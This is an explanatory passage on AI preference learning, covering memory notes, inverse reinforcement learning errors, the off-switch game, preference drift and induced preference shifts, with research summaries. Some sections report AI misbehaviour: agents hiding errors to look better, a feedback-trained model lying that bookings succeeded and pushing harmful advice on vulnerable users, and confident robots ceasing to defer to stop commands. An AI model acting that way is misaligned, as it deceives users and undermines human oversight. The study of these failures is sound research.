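The most direct remedy is to let people see and change what the assistant has stored. The major assistants offer some way to view, edit or delete memories, and to turn memory off. In ChatGPT the settings are under "Personalization", and in Claude and Gemini they are in the memory section. Google also lets people block particular information from coming up again while keeping personalization on. These controls only work if people check them, and many users don't know they exist. Even someone who checks may see "dislikes olives", agree that they once said something like that, and keep the entry.

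Expiry dates would remove the marathon note without any effort from the person, but they are hard to choose. A training plan might last six months and a nut allergy a lifetime, so a single limit would either keep the first too long or delete the second too soon. Zep instead attaches dates to each fact and links it to the conversation it came from, so that a later statement can mark an earlier one as out of date. It cannot detect a change that nobody mentions, such as a torn ligament. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) warns that memory systems like this are not neutral, because someone still has to decide what to store, how to summarize it and when to forget it.

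A third approach is to limit each preference to the context where it arose. Del Rosario does this manually, using separate chatbots for different parts of his life and an anonymous mode for sensitive subjects. In doing so, he loses some of the benefits of memory that he values, such as having an assistant know that his children need car seats on a road trip. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has drafted legislation that goes further for teenagers. It would require a chatbot's memory to be wiped between sessions, to stop the chatbot from building on harmful states of mind.

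Developers can also instruct the model to check whether a preference applies. When Lu and colleagues did this, the share of pairs for which GPT-6 Astra wrote two suitable answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. In the multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 5 wrongly followed the preference in 3.6% of cases, down from 11.5%. But seven of the eight models also followed the preference less often when it did apply.

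The assistant could ask the person before using a note. Suppose that wrongly using or ignoring the note wastes five minutes of the person's time, and answering a question takes one. If the assistant estimates a 50% chance that the note applies, guessing wastes 2.5 minutes on average, so it should ask. If it puts the chance above 80% or below 20%, guessing wastes less than a minute on average, so it should guess instead.

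This only works if the assistant has a reasonable estimate of that chance, which a note without context does not provide. With only "dislikes olives" on file, the assistant might be 95% sure the person wants a pizza without them, and so would never ask. If the note had also mentioned the sister, the assistant could have asked whether she was coming to dinner.

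## How preferences are misread, and why more shared work may not help

An assistant that has recorded only "dislikes olives" would learn nothing useful from twenty more meals that the same person cooked for their sister. Each meal without olives would strengthen its mistaken conclusion. More shared work should help a machine that has seen too little of its partner, but it may not help one with a wrong model of its partner, because that machine will misinterpret the new evidence as it did the old. Researchers call this second problem *misspecification*.

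### Ten pizzas with late sauce

The robot from the earlier example is learning whether its partner prefers cheese first or sauce first, with rewards of +1 and −1 and a rationality coefficient (β) of 1. Someone who prefers cheese first will still start with the sauce 12% of the time, so after one pizza there is a 12% chance that the robot favours the wrong order. In this example more shared work is enough to solve the problem, because the chance falls to 4% after three pizzas and 0.2% after nine.

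Now suppose the sauce always arrives late. The person doesn't care about the order but would rather not wait, so they put the cheese on first ten times in a row. A robot that ignores the delay treats each pizza as a free choice and multiplies the odds on "prefers cheese first" by e², or 7.4, each time. After ten pizzas the odds are e²⁰, about 485 million to one, in favor of a preference the person doesn't have. If somebody then fixes the delay, the robot needs to see ten sauce-first pizzas in a row to get back to even odds.

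The robot would do much better if it had started with even a 1% probability that the sauce was never there in time.

| Cheese-first pizzas in a row | Odds on "prefers cheese first" if the robot ignores the delay | Odds if it allows a 1% chance of a constant delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 59 to 1 |
| 10 | 485 million to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| 20 | 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 9 to 1 |
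| 50 | 3 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

The odds in the last column rise and then fall. Someone who prefers cheese first should slip about once every eight pizzas, so a long run without a slip suggests that they had no choice. More work corrects the error, but only because the robot's list of explanations included the true one from the start. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found that the results can be catastrophic when a machine is wrong about which options a person had, as reported in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

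### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants

Evidence about behaviour can't distinguish between some explanations of it, even if the machine considers every possible one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls inverse reinforcement learning inherently ill-posed for this reason, although varied environments can remove much of the ambiguity if the person always chooses well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse ambiguity, which arises when the machine doesn't know how well the person chooses.

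They separate what a person wants, the reward function, from the *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The machine observes only the resulting policy. Any reward function can explain any policy if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that produces that policy whatever the person wants. So even a complete record of someone's behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

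Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, an idea known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour.

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They follow the same policy whatever they want |
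| Whatever they happen to do at each moment | They always take the best immediate action |
| The opposite of whatever they do | They always take the worst immediate action |

Given the policy, a short program can produce any of these absurd explanations. Every explanation, including the true one, already contains the policy, because applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore nearly as simple as any explanation can be. An explanation in which the person wants the opposite of everything they really want, and reliably fails to get it, is also about as simple as the true one.

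The last step is to show that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. A sensible explanation has to include a lot of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to specify what counts as an error, which people disagree about. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is very short.

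One reply to this argument is that people work out each other's preferences all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not get from observation. They hope a machine with a few such assumptions could learn the rest from data. The Boltzmann rule is already such an assumption, because a positive β rules out people who reliably do the opposite of what they want. The argument therefore doesn't count against the pizza robot, which never relied on simplicity alone. But the reply works in practice only if a machine can learn preferences from assumptions that are roughly right.

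### How much damage a small error can do

Skalse and Abate studied this with a machine with unlimited data, so any mistake must come from its model of the person. They measured the distance between the inferred and true reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies in the same order.

Their results show that if the machine is even slightly wrong about how actions change the world, or about the discount rate, which sets how much the person cares about later rewards, nothing guarantees a distance below 0.5. At a distance of 0.5, the two reward functions are almost unrelated. If the person's behaviour differs slightly from what the model predicts, the standard models can't guarantee any distance below 1.

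A tiny error in the assumed discount rate can grow. Suppose leaving the pans dirty gains someone 900 tonight and loses them 1,000 tomorrow. They count tomorrow's gains and losses at 0.9 of their value, so the two cancel out and they don't mind either way. A machine that assumes 0.91 counts tomorrow's loss as 910, so it infers from their indifference that dirty pans are worth 910 tonight. By the person's own discount rate, it now overvalues leaving the pans by 10. If their preferences about toppings are worth about 1, this error will outweigh them.

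Getting β wrong is much less serious in this setting. It stretches or shrinks the whole inferred reward function but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a bound, within limits, on how far the person's behaviour can fall short by the machine's standards when β is wrong. The bound grows with the square of the relative error, so it is a hundred times smaller for a 10% error in β than for a 100% error. The pizza robot did do worse with a wrong β in simulation, but it had limited data and a goal reward of fixed size, so stretching the preferences changed their weight relative to the goal.

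Skalse and Abate proved what can go wrong in the worst case, not what usually goes wrong. Their proofs allow almost any reward function, while the pizza robot is limited to those it can build from eight features. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such a restriction might exclude the damaging cases, but it helps only if the remaining functions include the person's true preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out in more detail which errors each of many models can tolerate.

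### Where wrong models come from

Researchers have long known that the standard models don't fit people. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve them: adding detail by hand and learning from data how people choose. Adding detail by hand requires somebody to identify the many things the models leave out.

The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random, but people tend to repeat the same ones. Someone who always underestimates how long dough takes to rise will eat late every time, and a machine using this rule will infer that they like late dinners. A missing feature can mislead the machine just as consistently.

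People also act on false beliefs. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. With prior information that Ben hates anchovies, a machine can infer that he probably made a mistake, which is a good reason to give machines some general knowledge of people in advance. Even when a machine can identify a false belief, it may be unclear what it should do. De Font-Reaulx also imagines someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it is harmless, and asks whether a machine should help them smoke.

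Limited skill can look like a preference too. A cook who buys ready-made dough may prefer hand-stretched dough but be unable to make it. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean someone wanted to fail. Beginners are especially hard to interpret because they improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that in the earlier models of human feedback it reviews, the person's policy stays fixed over time.

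Habits are even harder to interpret. Someone who puts cheese on first because their mother did fits the first of the absurd explanations above, in which a person does the same thing whatever they want. The machine can't distinguish this habit from a strong preference by watching more repetitions, since both produce the same pizzas. It could learn more by making the usual order inconvenient, for instance by leaving the cheese across the room. A person who then starts with the sauce probably never cared much about the order, but one who fetches the cheese anyway may care a great deal or just have a stubborn habit.

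Finally, people often act on someone else's wishes. Villin and Dimitrakakis, in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), model a person's reward as their own enjoyment plus a share of what others enjoy:

reward = own enjoyment + λ × average enjoyment of the others

The number λ measures altruism. It is 0 for someone who ignores other people and negative for someone who wants to spite them. Suppose olives are worth 1 to the cook and −3 to their sister, and λ is 0.5. When the two eat together, olives are worth 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5 to the cook, who leaves them out. When the cook eats with a colleague who has no opinion about olives, olives are worth 1, and the cook adds them. A machine that observed only the family dinners would infer that the cook mildly disliked olives.

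Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that observing each person in two sufficiently different groups can reveal everyone's own enjoyment, up to a constant. In the best case, adding one person to the pool and observing three different groups is enough. Without this variety, a machine may fail to distinguish enjoyment from altruism, and they found that using the resulting estimates to try to produce helpful behaviour can lead to hostile behaviour instead. Their model assumes that people know each other's tastes and care equally about everyone they are with, although most people care more about their sister than about a colleague. The model also doesn't account for orders, so an employee who puts cheese on first because the manager insists would still appear to enjoy it.

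### When the person sees only part of the work

A machine can also misread feedback because the person is wrong about what the machine did. This matters for chat assistants and software agents because developers commonly train them with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour. The usual version assumes that people see everything relevant. Lang, Foote and colleagues studied what happens when they don't in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

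In their main example, an agent installs software and the person sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a particular program, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed, and suppressed the error.

Suppose skipping the program is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a suppressed failure −6. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log means a failure was hidden will value the log at −1.2. They will prefer it to an error message, so training will favour suppressing errors unless the person puts that chance above 83%.

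Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, in which the machine scores better by making people overestimate its work. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the machine gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, like a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Lang and colleagues proved that, if there is no randomness in what the person sees, at least one of these faults must appear whenever no behaviour both looks best and is best.

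More feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because the person will make the same mistake each time. A better approach is to model what the person believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated person. The standard method never found the best behaviour, while the method that allowed for the person's limited view found it in three tests, one of them by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the person whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could show how the person would value each case.

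When there is no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the model of the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the values the machine infers. This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's, but it concerns a different kind of error.

Modelling a person's beliefs about every step of a long task is still unrealistic. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling their beliefs about a few important features instead. In their example, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A machine with an accurate model of these people's beliefs could infer that they valued grasping, and learn to grasp. They show that the ambiguity about what a person values disappears if the person's beliefs about the examples they see cover all the combinations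 of features that can occur. They suggest using large pretrained models to represent people's beliefs, but the work is theoretical and they have not tested this idea.

### Checking the machine's model

As a safeguard, a machine can check whether any preference on its list explains what its partner does. Suppose a robot knows only one feature, the number of containers on the table, and can bring one, two or three. If the person likes containers, three is best, and if they dislike them, one is best. If the person asks for two, no weight on this feature makes two the best choice, so the robot must be missing something, such as the size of the table.

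Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, turned this idea into a test. Their simulated robot obeys its first ten orders. After each one, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those preferences. If it often would not have, it is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

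However, the test can't detect the late sauce, because "prefers cheese first" explains those pizzas very well. If anything, the pizzas fit that preference too well, since at β = 1 someone with that preference would put cheese on first thirty times in a row only about 2% of the time. A robot could notice this, but if it also estimates β from the same pizzas, it will infer that its partner is unusually careful.

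The robot could quickly settle the matter by asking, "Do you like the cheese on first, or was the sauce late?" But a robot that uses expected information to decide when to ask will not ask here, because at odds of 485 million to one it expects to learn less than a millionth of a bit. Designers would have to make it ask before it becomes so confident, or at regular intervals regardless of its confidence. The answers would still be imperfect evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people say about their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

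A person can also test the machine. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test, in which a few well-chosen situations stand in for all the roads a driver might meet. Suppose someone values cheese first at 1 and each extra container on the table at −2. They could ask the robot two questions:

- With the same number of containers on the table, would it choose cheese first or sauce first?
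- Would it choose cheese first with one extra container, or sauce first without it?

A robot that answers "cheese first" and then "sauce first" must have a positive weight on cheese first and a negative weight on containers that is larger in magnitude. It will therefore agree with the person about every choice that involves only these two features. A robot with weights of 3 on cheese first and −1 on containers would pass the first question and fail the second.

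Brown and colleagues developed a general method for building such tests, which lists every comparison the robot must get right and removes those that follow from the others. For one simulated island, two questions were enough. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests identified aligned and misaligned robots with 100% accuracy, and one needed only six questions. A test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate in a small pilot.

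The guarantees hold only if the robot acts consistently on its reward function and that function uses the same features as the person's. A person who can only watch what the robot does in each situation can't be certain that it would do the same next time. The test also has to check for the right preferences. People can rarely write down their own weights, so Brown and colleagues have a machine infer them from a person's answers and then write the test. If the robot's designers instead inferred the weights from the ten pizzas with late sauce, the robot would pass the test even if those weights were wrong.

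### Why a confident machine stops deferring

If all these checks fail, the person can still tell the machine to stop. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others described the *off-switch game*, a model of whether the machine should obey. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +1 if the robot is right about what the person wants and −1 if it is wrong, and switching off is worth 0. Let p be the probability that the robot is right, and e the probability that the person makes the wrong decision about whether to stop it.

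| What the robot does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2p − 1 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for the person's decision | p − e |

The robot should wait for the person when p, the probability it assigns to being right, is between e, the person's error rate, and 1 − e. For example, if the person is wrong 5% of the time, the robot should wait when it is between 5% and 95% sure that it is right. It waits because the person may know something that it doesn't, and this reason disappears as the robot becomes certain.

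After ten pizzas with late sauce, the robot would wait only for someone who makes fewer than about two mistakes in a billion decisions. With anyone else, it would put the cheese on first and treat any objection as a mistake. If the person made it stop and it learned from this, each stop would divide its odds that they prefer the cheese first by 19, so it would take seven stops in a row to change its mind. Until then, the robot would calculate that it was acting in the person's interest.

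Milli and colleagues studied a robot that decides, over many rounds, whether to follow a person's orders. If the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate of the person's preferences never does worse on average than always obeying, and it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. As the robot learns the person's preferences, it obeys less often, until it follows an order only when it would have chosen the same action itself.

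The same decline in obedience is dangerous if the robot's model is wrong. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually reached the full benefit. They therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few, and having robots lean towards obedience until their models improve. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, so the results don't cover people who make the same bad decision every time.

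Deference also depends on someone objecting. The person in the kitchen doesn't care about the order, so they have no reason to stop a robot that brings the cheese first. If the robot counts their silence as approval, it will become even more confident that it was right.

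## What happens when preferences change, or the machine changes them

A robot with the right model of its partner can still end up wrong, because people's preferences change. Suppose someone preferred to put the cheese on first and did so for twenty pizzas. This week they have started with the sauce three times, and the robot has to work out why.

### Four explanations for the same three pizzas

| Explanation | Example | What would distinguish it |
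|---|---|---|
| Their preference changed | They now like the cheese on top, where it crisps | They keep starting with the sauce, whatever else changes |
| Their circumstances changed | This week's cheese is frozen and needs time to thaw | They go back to cheese first when it comes thawed |
| They are still finding out what they like | They had never tried the sauce first | Their choices vary for a while and then settle |
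| They have adapted to the robot | The robot is slow with the cheese, so they use the wait to spread the sauce | They go back to cheese first when the robot speeds up |

The robot should give up its old belief only if the preference has changed. If the cheese is frozen, the belief will be right again next week. If the person is experimenting, it is too early to settle on either order. If they are adapting to the robot's slowness, the robot should get faster.

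These explanations can also overlap. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that acting on a preference can change it, mostly when the preference was weak or uncertain. Someone who tries the sauce first for a week may come to prefer it partly because they chose it.

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi et al., 2026) followed six blind people who walked through a museum with a guide robot once a week for three weeks. When something blocked the way, participants could speak to the people nearby or have the robot do it. One man never had the robot speak for him in the first week, but did so 57% of the time in the second and 12.5% in the third. Another participant's use of the robot to speak rose from 20% to 100% and stayed there.

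These numbers alone don't explain the changes. Hata and colleagues think the first man preferred to act for himself but used the robot in noisy or crowded places, while the second came to trust it. A third participant said she had discovered that people paid more attention to the robot's voice than to hers. She had also learned to wait when the robot shuffled back and forth, because it was looking for a way through. The obstacles also changed every week, and some percentages seem to be based on only seven or eight interactions.

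### How quickly to forget

As in the late-sauce example, a robot that assumes preferences never change and has seen twenty cheese-first pizzas must see twenty sauce-first ones before its odds are even again.

The robot can instead allow for *preference drift*, a change in a person's preferences over time, by assuming a small probability c that the preference has flipped since the last pizza. If p is its probability for "cheese first", it starts each new pizza with

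p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c

and then applies Bayes' rule as before. With c at 5%, the robot never becomes more than about 99% sure, because some doubt returns before every pizza.

| Sauce-first pizzas in a row, after twenty cheese-first | "Cheese first" if preferences are fixed | If c is 1% | If c is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 1 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 1 | Almost 1 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Almost 1 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
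| 3 | Almost 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.50 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

The robot that adapts fastest also overreacts to slips. Someone who still prefers cheese first will slip twice in a row about once in 80 pizzas, and the robot with c at 5% will then favour the wrong order. A single slip does less harm, since the next cheese-first pizza brings the robot's belief that they prefer cheese first back up to 0.94.

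A simpler method, a *forgetting factor*, gives old evidence less weight. If the robot multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by 0.9 at each new pizza, twenty cheese-first pizzas count as about nine. After six sauce-first pizzas, the robot considers both orders equally likely again.

With *change detection*, the robot keeps its belief until enough surprises accumulate. For example, it could keep a score, adding a point for every sauce-first pizza and subtracting one for every cheese-first pizza, without going below zero. When the score reaches three, the robot would reset its belief to even odds. It would take about four pizzas on average to notice a real change, and would raise a false alarm about once in 600 pizzas.

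Forgetting an old preference is wasteful if it is going to return. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* instead represents a person as having several "preference modes" and models how they switch between them when others around them behave differently. A robot that did this could keep the cheese-first mode until the frozen cheese ran out.

The chance that preferences change may not be constant either. *PEARL* (2026) argues that people's preferences usually change quickly for a while and then settle. To test this pattern, it shifted the preferences of 75% of users over the first three of ten rounds. Every method did much worse during those rounds. The paper's proposed method explored during the change, and by the tenth round it was 3.6 points ahead of a method that always chose what looked best.

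### Telling a change from a slip

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how consistent people's choices are over up to two weeks. In each of three to five sessions, 404 people chose 60 times which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, and more often when a comparison involved difficult trade-offs. The 12% slip rate in the cheese example is within that range.

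Some of the inconsistency looked like real change. Models fitted to a person's choices in different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent people than for the 147 most consistent. Predictions for the less consistent group also tended to get worse over time.

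Many people relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case a machine should give more weight to their earlier choices. But if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should give more weight to the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that machines need to learn people's reasons too. A machine can at least repeat a question within one sitting to estimate how often someone slips. If their answers differ more between days than within a day, that suggests their preferences have changed.

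### How a robot's help can confirm its mistakes

The late sauce in the previous section was an accident, but a robot can cause the same problem itself. Suppose the robot is confident that the person prefers "cheese first", so it brings the cheese and leaves the sauce in storage until the person asks for it. The person now prefers to start with the sauce, which is worth 1 to them, but waiting for it subtracts 3 from its value. Starting with the sauce is therefore worth 1 − 3 = −2 and starting with the cheese is worth −1, so with β = 1 they start with the cheese 73% of the time.

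If the robot treats these as free choices, it will think the person still prefers cheese first and keep bringing the cheese first, and the person will keep using it. Allowing for drift doesn't help much. The person waits for the sauce on two given pizzas in a row only 7% of the time. After a single sauce-first pizza, the next cheese-first one restores most of the robot's confidence that the person prefers cheese first.

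A robot that accounted for the wait would interpret the same pizzas differently. Someone who still preferred cheese first would start with it 99% of the time, so each cheese-first pizza should multiply the odds of that preference by only 1.4, not 7.4. A sauce-first pizza should divide them by 40, because hardly anyone would wait for the sauce unless they wanted it. The robot could also bring both containers now and then, which would take up a little table space but give the person a real choice.

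If the robot does neither, the person may stop asking for the sauce, much as two partners can settle on using the table when both would rather hand things over. After a few months, the person may even come to like cheese first. The robot's belief would then be correct, but only because the robot had made it so. A change in someone's preferences caused by the machine's behaviour is called an *induced preference shift*.

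### What studies over several weeks have found

Researchers have begun to look for such shifts in people who use chatbots. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, they asked people whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

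| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The random assignment is good evidence that the content of the conversations caused the shift towards AI. The shift away from humans was significantly larger with personal topics than with non-personal ones, but not with open-ended ones. People also only reported what they would choose, and they may behave differently when they have a problem to discuss.

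Part of the shift may come from people discovering how supportive an AI can be. In shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a human or an AI for five minutes about an emotional experience. After the conversation, those who had asked for a human but got an AI rated its emotional support as highly as people who had chosen an AI had expected to. They may still have wanted a supportive listener but changed their minds about who could be one.

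Personalization doesn't seem necessary for people's attitudes to change. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another used a survey about the person, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, at about the same rate with all three versions. They also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except when they used the survey version. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show how much attitudes would have changed without one.

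*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect from a three-week study in which people completed 12 sessions.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that, in trials with 3,534 people, models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user were appealing at first but became less so over four weeks. Over the same period, people showed more signs of attachment and more intention to seek AI companionship, with no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. A system that inferred preferences from how often people came back would therefore wrongly estimate that they were enjoying it more over time.

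### Why training can reward changing people

None of these studies shows that a chatbot shifts people's preferences because doing so earns it more reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, used theory to show when a machine would have that incentive. They extend the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function depends on a cognitive state, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's action a affects both the state of the world, s, and θ:

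P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

An action can score highly under one θ and badly under another, and nothing in the model determines which score should count. Carroll and colleagues call this *normative ambiguity*. They say a machine influences someone if the person's θ develops differently than it would have if the machine had done nothing.

In the paper's main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and rates the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each one after that at +100. Three rounds add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A machine that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore change him. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective.

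Making the machine look only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't prevent every kind of unwanted influence. Such a machine will choose clickbait because it gets a click now, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it because it later makes the user trust the recommendations less.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.

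In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to a model that encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged the harmful behaviour in them, while giving the others appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

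Williams and colleagues had difficulty preventing this. Adding safety examples had little effect on the therapy model, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but led it to talk users out of booking.

The users were simulated, and another language model generated their ratings. Users who took harmful advice then had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training became unstable over longer ones. The results therefore show that training on ratings can teach a model to exploit weaknesses people already have, but not that it can teach a model to reshape someone's preferences over months.

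### Eight objectives, each with a cost

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by choosing a better objective. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation of each moment counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | It can reward changing Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It ignores earlier objections, so it rewards changing Bob even sooner |
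| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in old preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the machine | It gives up on helping people develop better preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, but the machine must leave the development of their preferences unchanged | It often permits nothing but inaction |
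| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | It allows clickbait, and the machine can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still lead the person away from those preferences |
| Unambiguous benefit (*ParetoUD*) | Everyone the person could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

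A machine can influence someone in unwanted ways by following their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A machine that follows this ambition will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the machine keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

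The last objective in the table is the most cautious. Suppose the person would have to fetch everything if the robot weren't there. Bringing the cheese and sauce together could be better than that for both the person who likes cheese first and the person they might become, who likes sauce first, so the robot could do it. It could not hide the sauce to encourage a cheese-first habit, because the sauce-first person would be worse off. In Bob's case, the machine can only do nothing, because the two Bobs disagree about every conspiracy theory.

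Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine knows every θ and how each action would change it, which no real machine does. Knowing less would make the choice of objective even harder. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably well without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food.

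One view is that the assistant should follow Alice's current preferences. She will eat the meal, and an assistant that overrules her gives her earlier self authority over her present one. A kitchen robot built on this view would bring the sauce first as soon as the person asked, whatever they did on the last twenty pizzas. That seems right for a preference this minor and easy to reverse. The view is less convincing when the machine helped produce the current preference. For instance, an assistant could have spent months soothing Alice's worries about her health because she gave it better ratings when it did.

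Another view gives more weight to later preferences, because people often judge an experience better once they have had it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change what a person values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds on this, warning that an assistant may keep people from such experiences by holding them to their present values. In the paper's simulations, stronger anchoring to past preferences made the population worse off, although faster updating could offset some of the harm.

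The paper also discusses Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. Suppose kneading dough by hand is worth −2 to a beginner today and would be worth 3 after a year of practice. If the robot counts only the present value, it should do the kneading. If it gives the future self more than 40% of the weight, it should leave some of the dough to the beginner.

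But the robot would be predicting a person who doesn't exist yet, and its own choice would help determine whether that person ever does. If it gave the future enough weight, it could justify almost any unwelcome treatment that people eventually come to like, including what happened to Bob. Before leaving someone the kneading for their own good, a robot should at least tell them why, so they can refuse.

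The third view is that the preferences that matter are those someone would have after careful thought with good information, regardless of when they have them. This view makes the strongest case for following Alice's original request, if she made it calmly after seeing a doctor and is now just hungry. It also explains why Keswani and colleagues might discount the choices of someone who was tired. But a machine can't observe careful thought directly, and a designer who decides which of Alice's preferences are the considered ones may choose those they agree with.

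When she first makes the request, her assistant could ask whether it should refuse every time, remind her once and then order, or wait twenty minutes before ordering. It could then follow a rule she had thought about, rather than guessing which request reflects her real values. She would still need a way to change the rule, since her health or her mind may change. She would also have to decide how hard it should be to change the rule when she is hungry.
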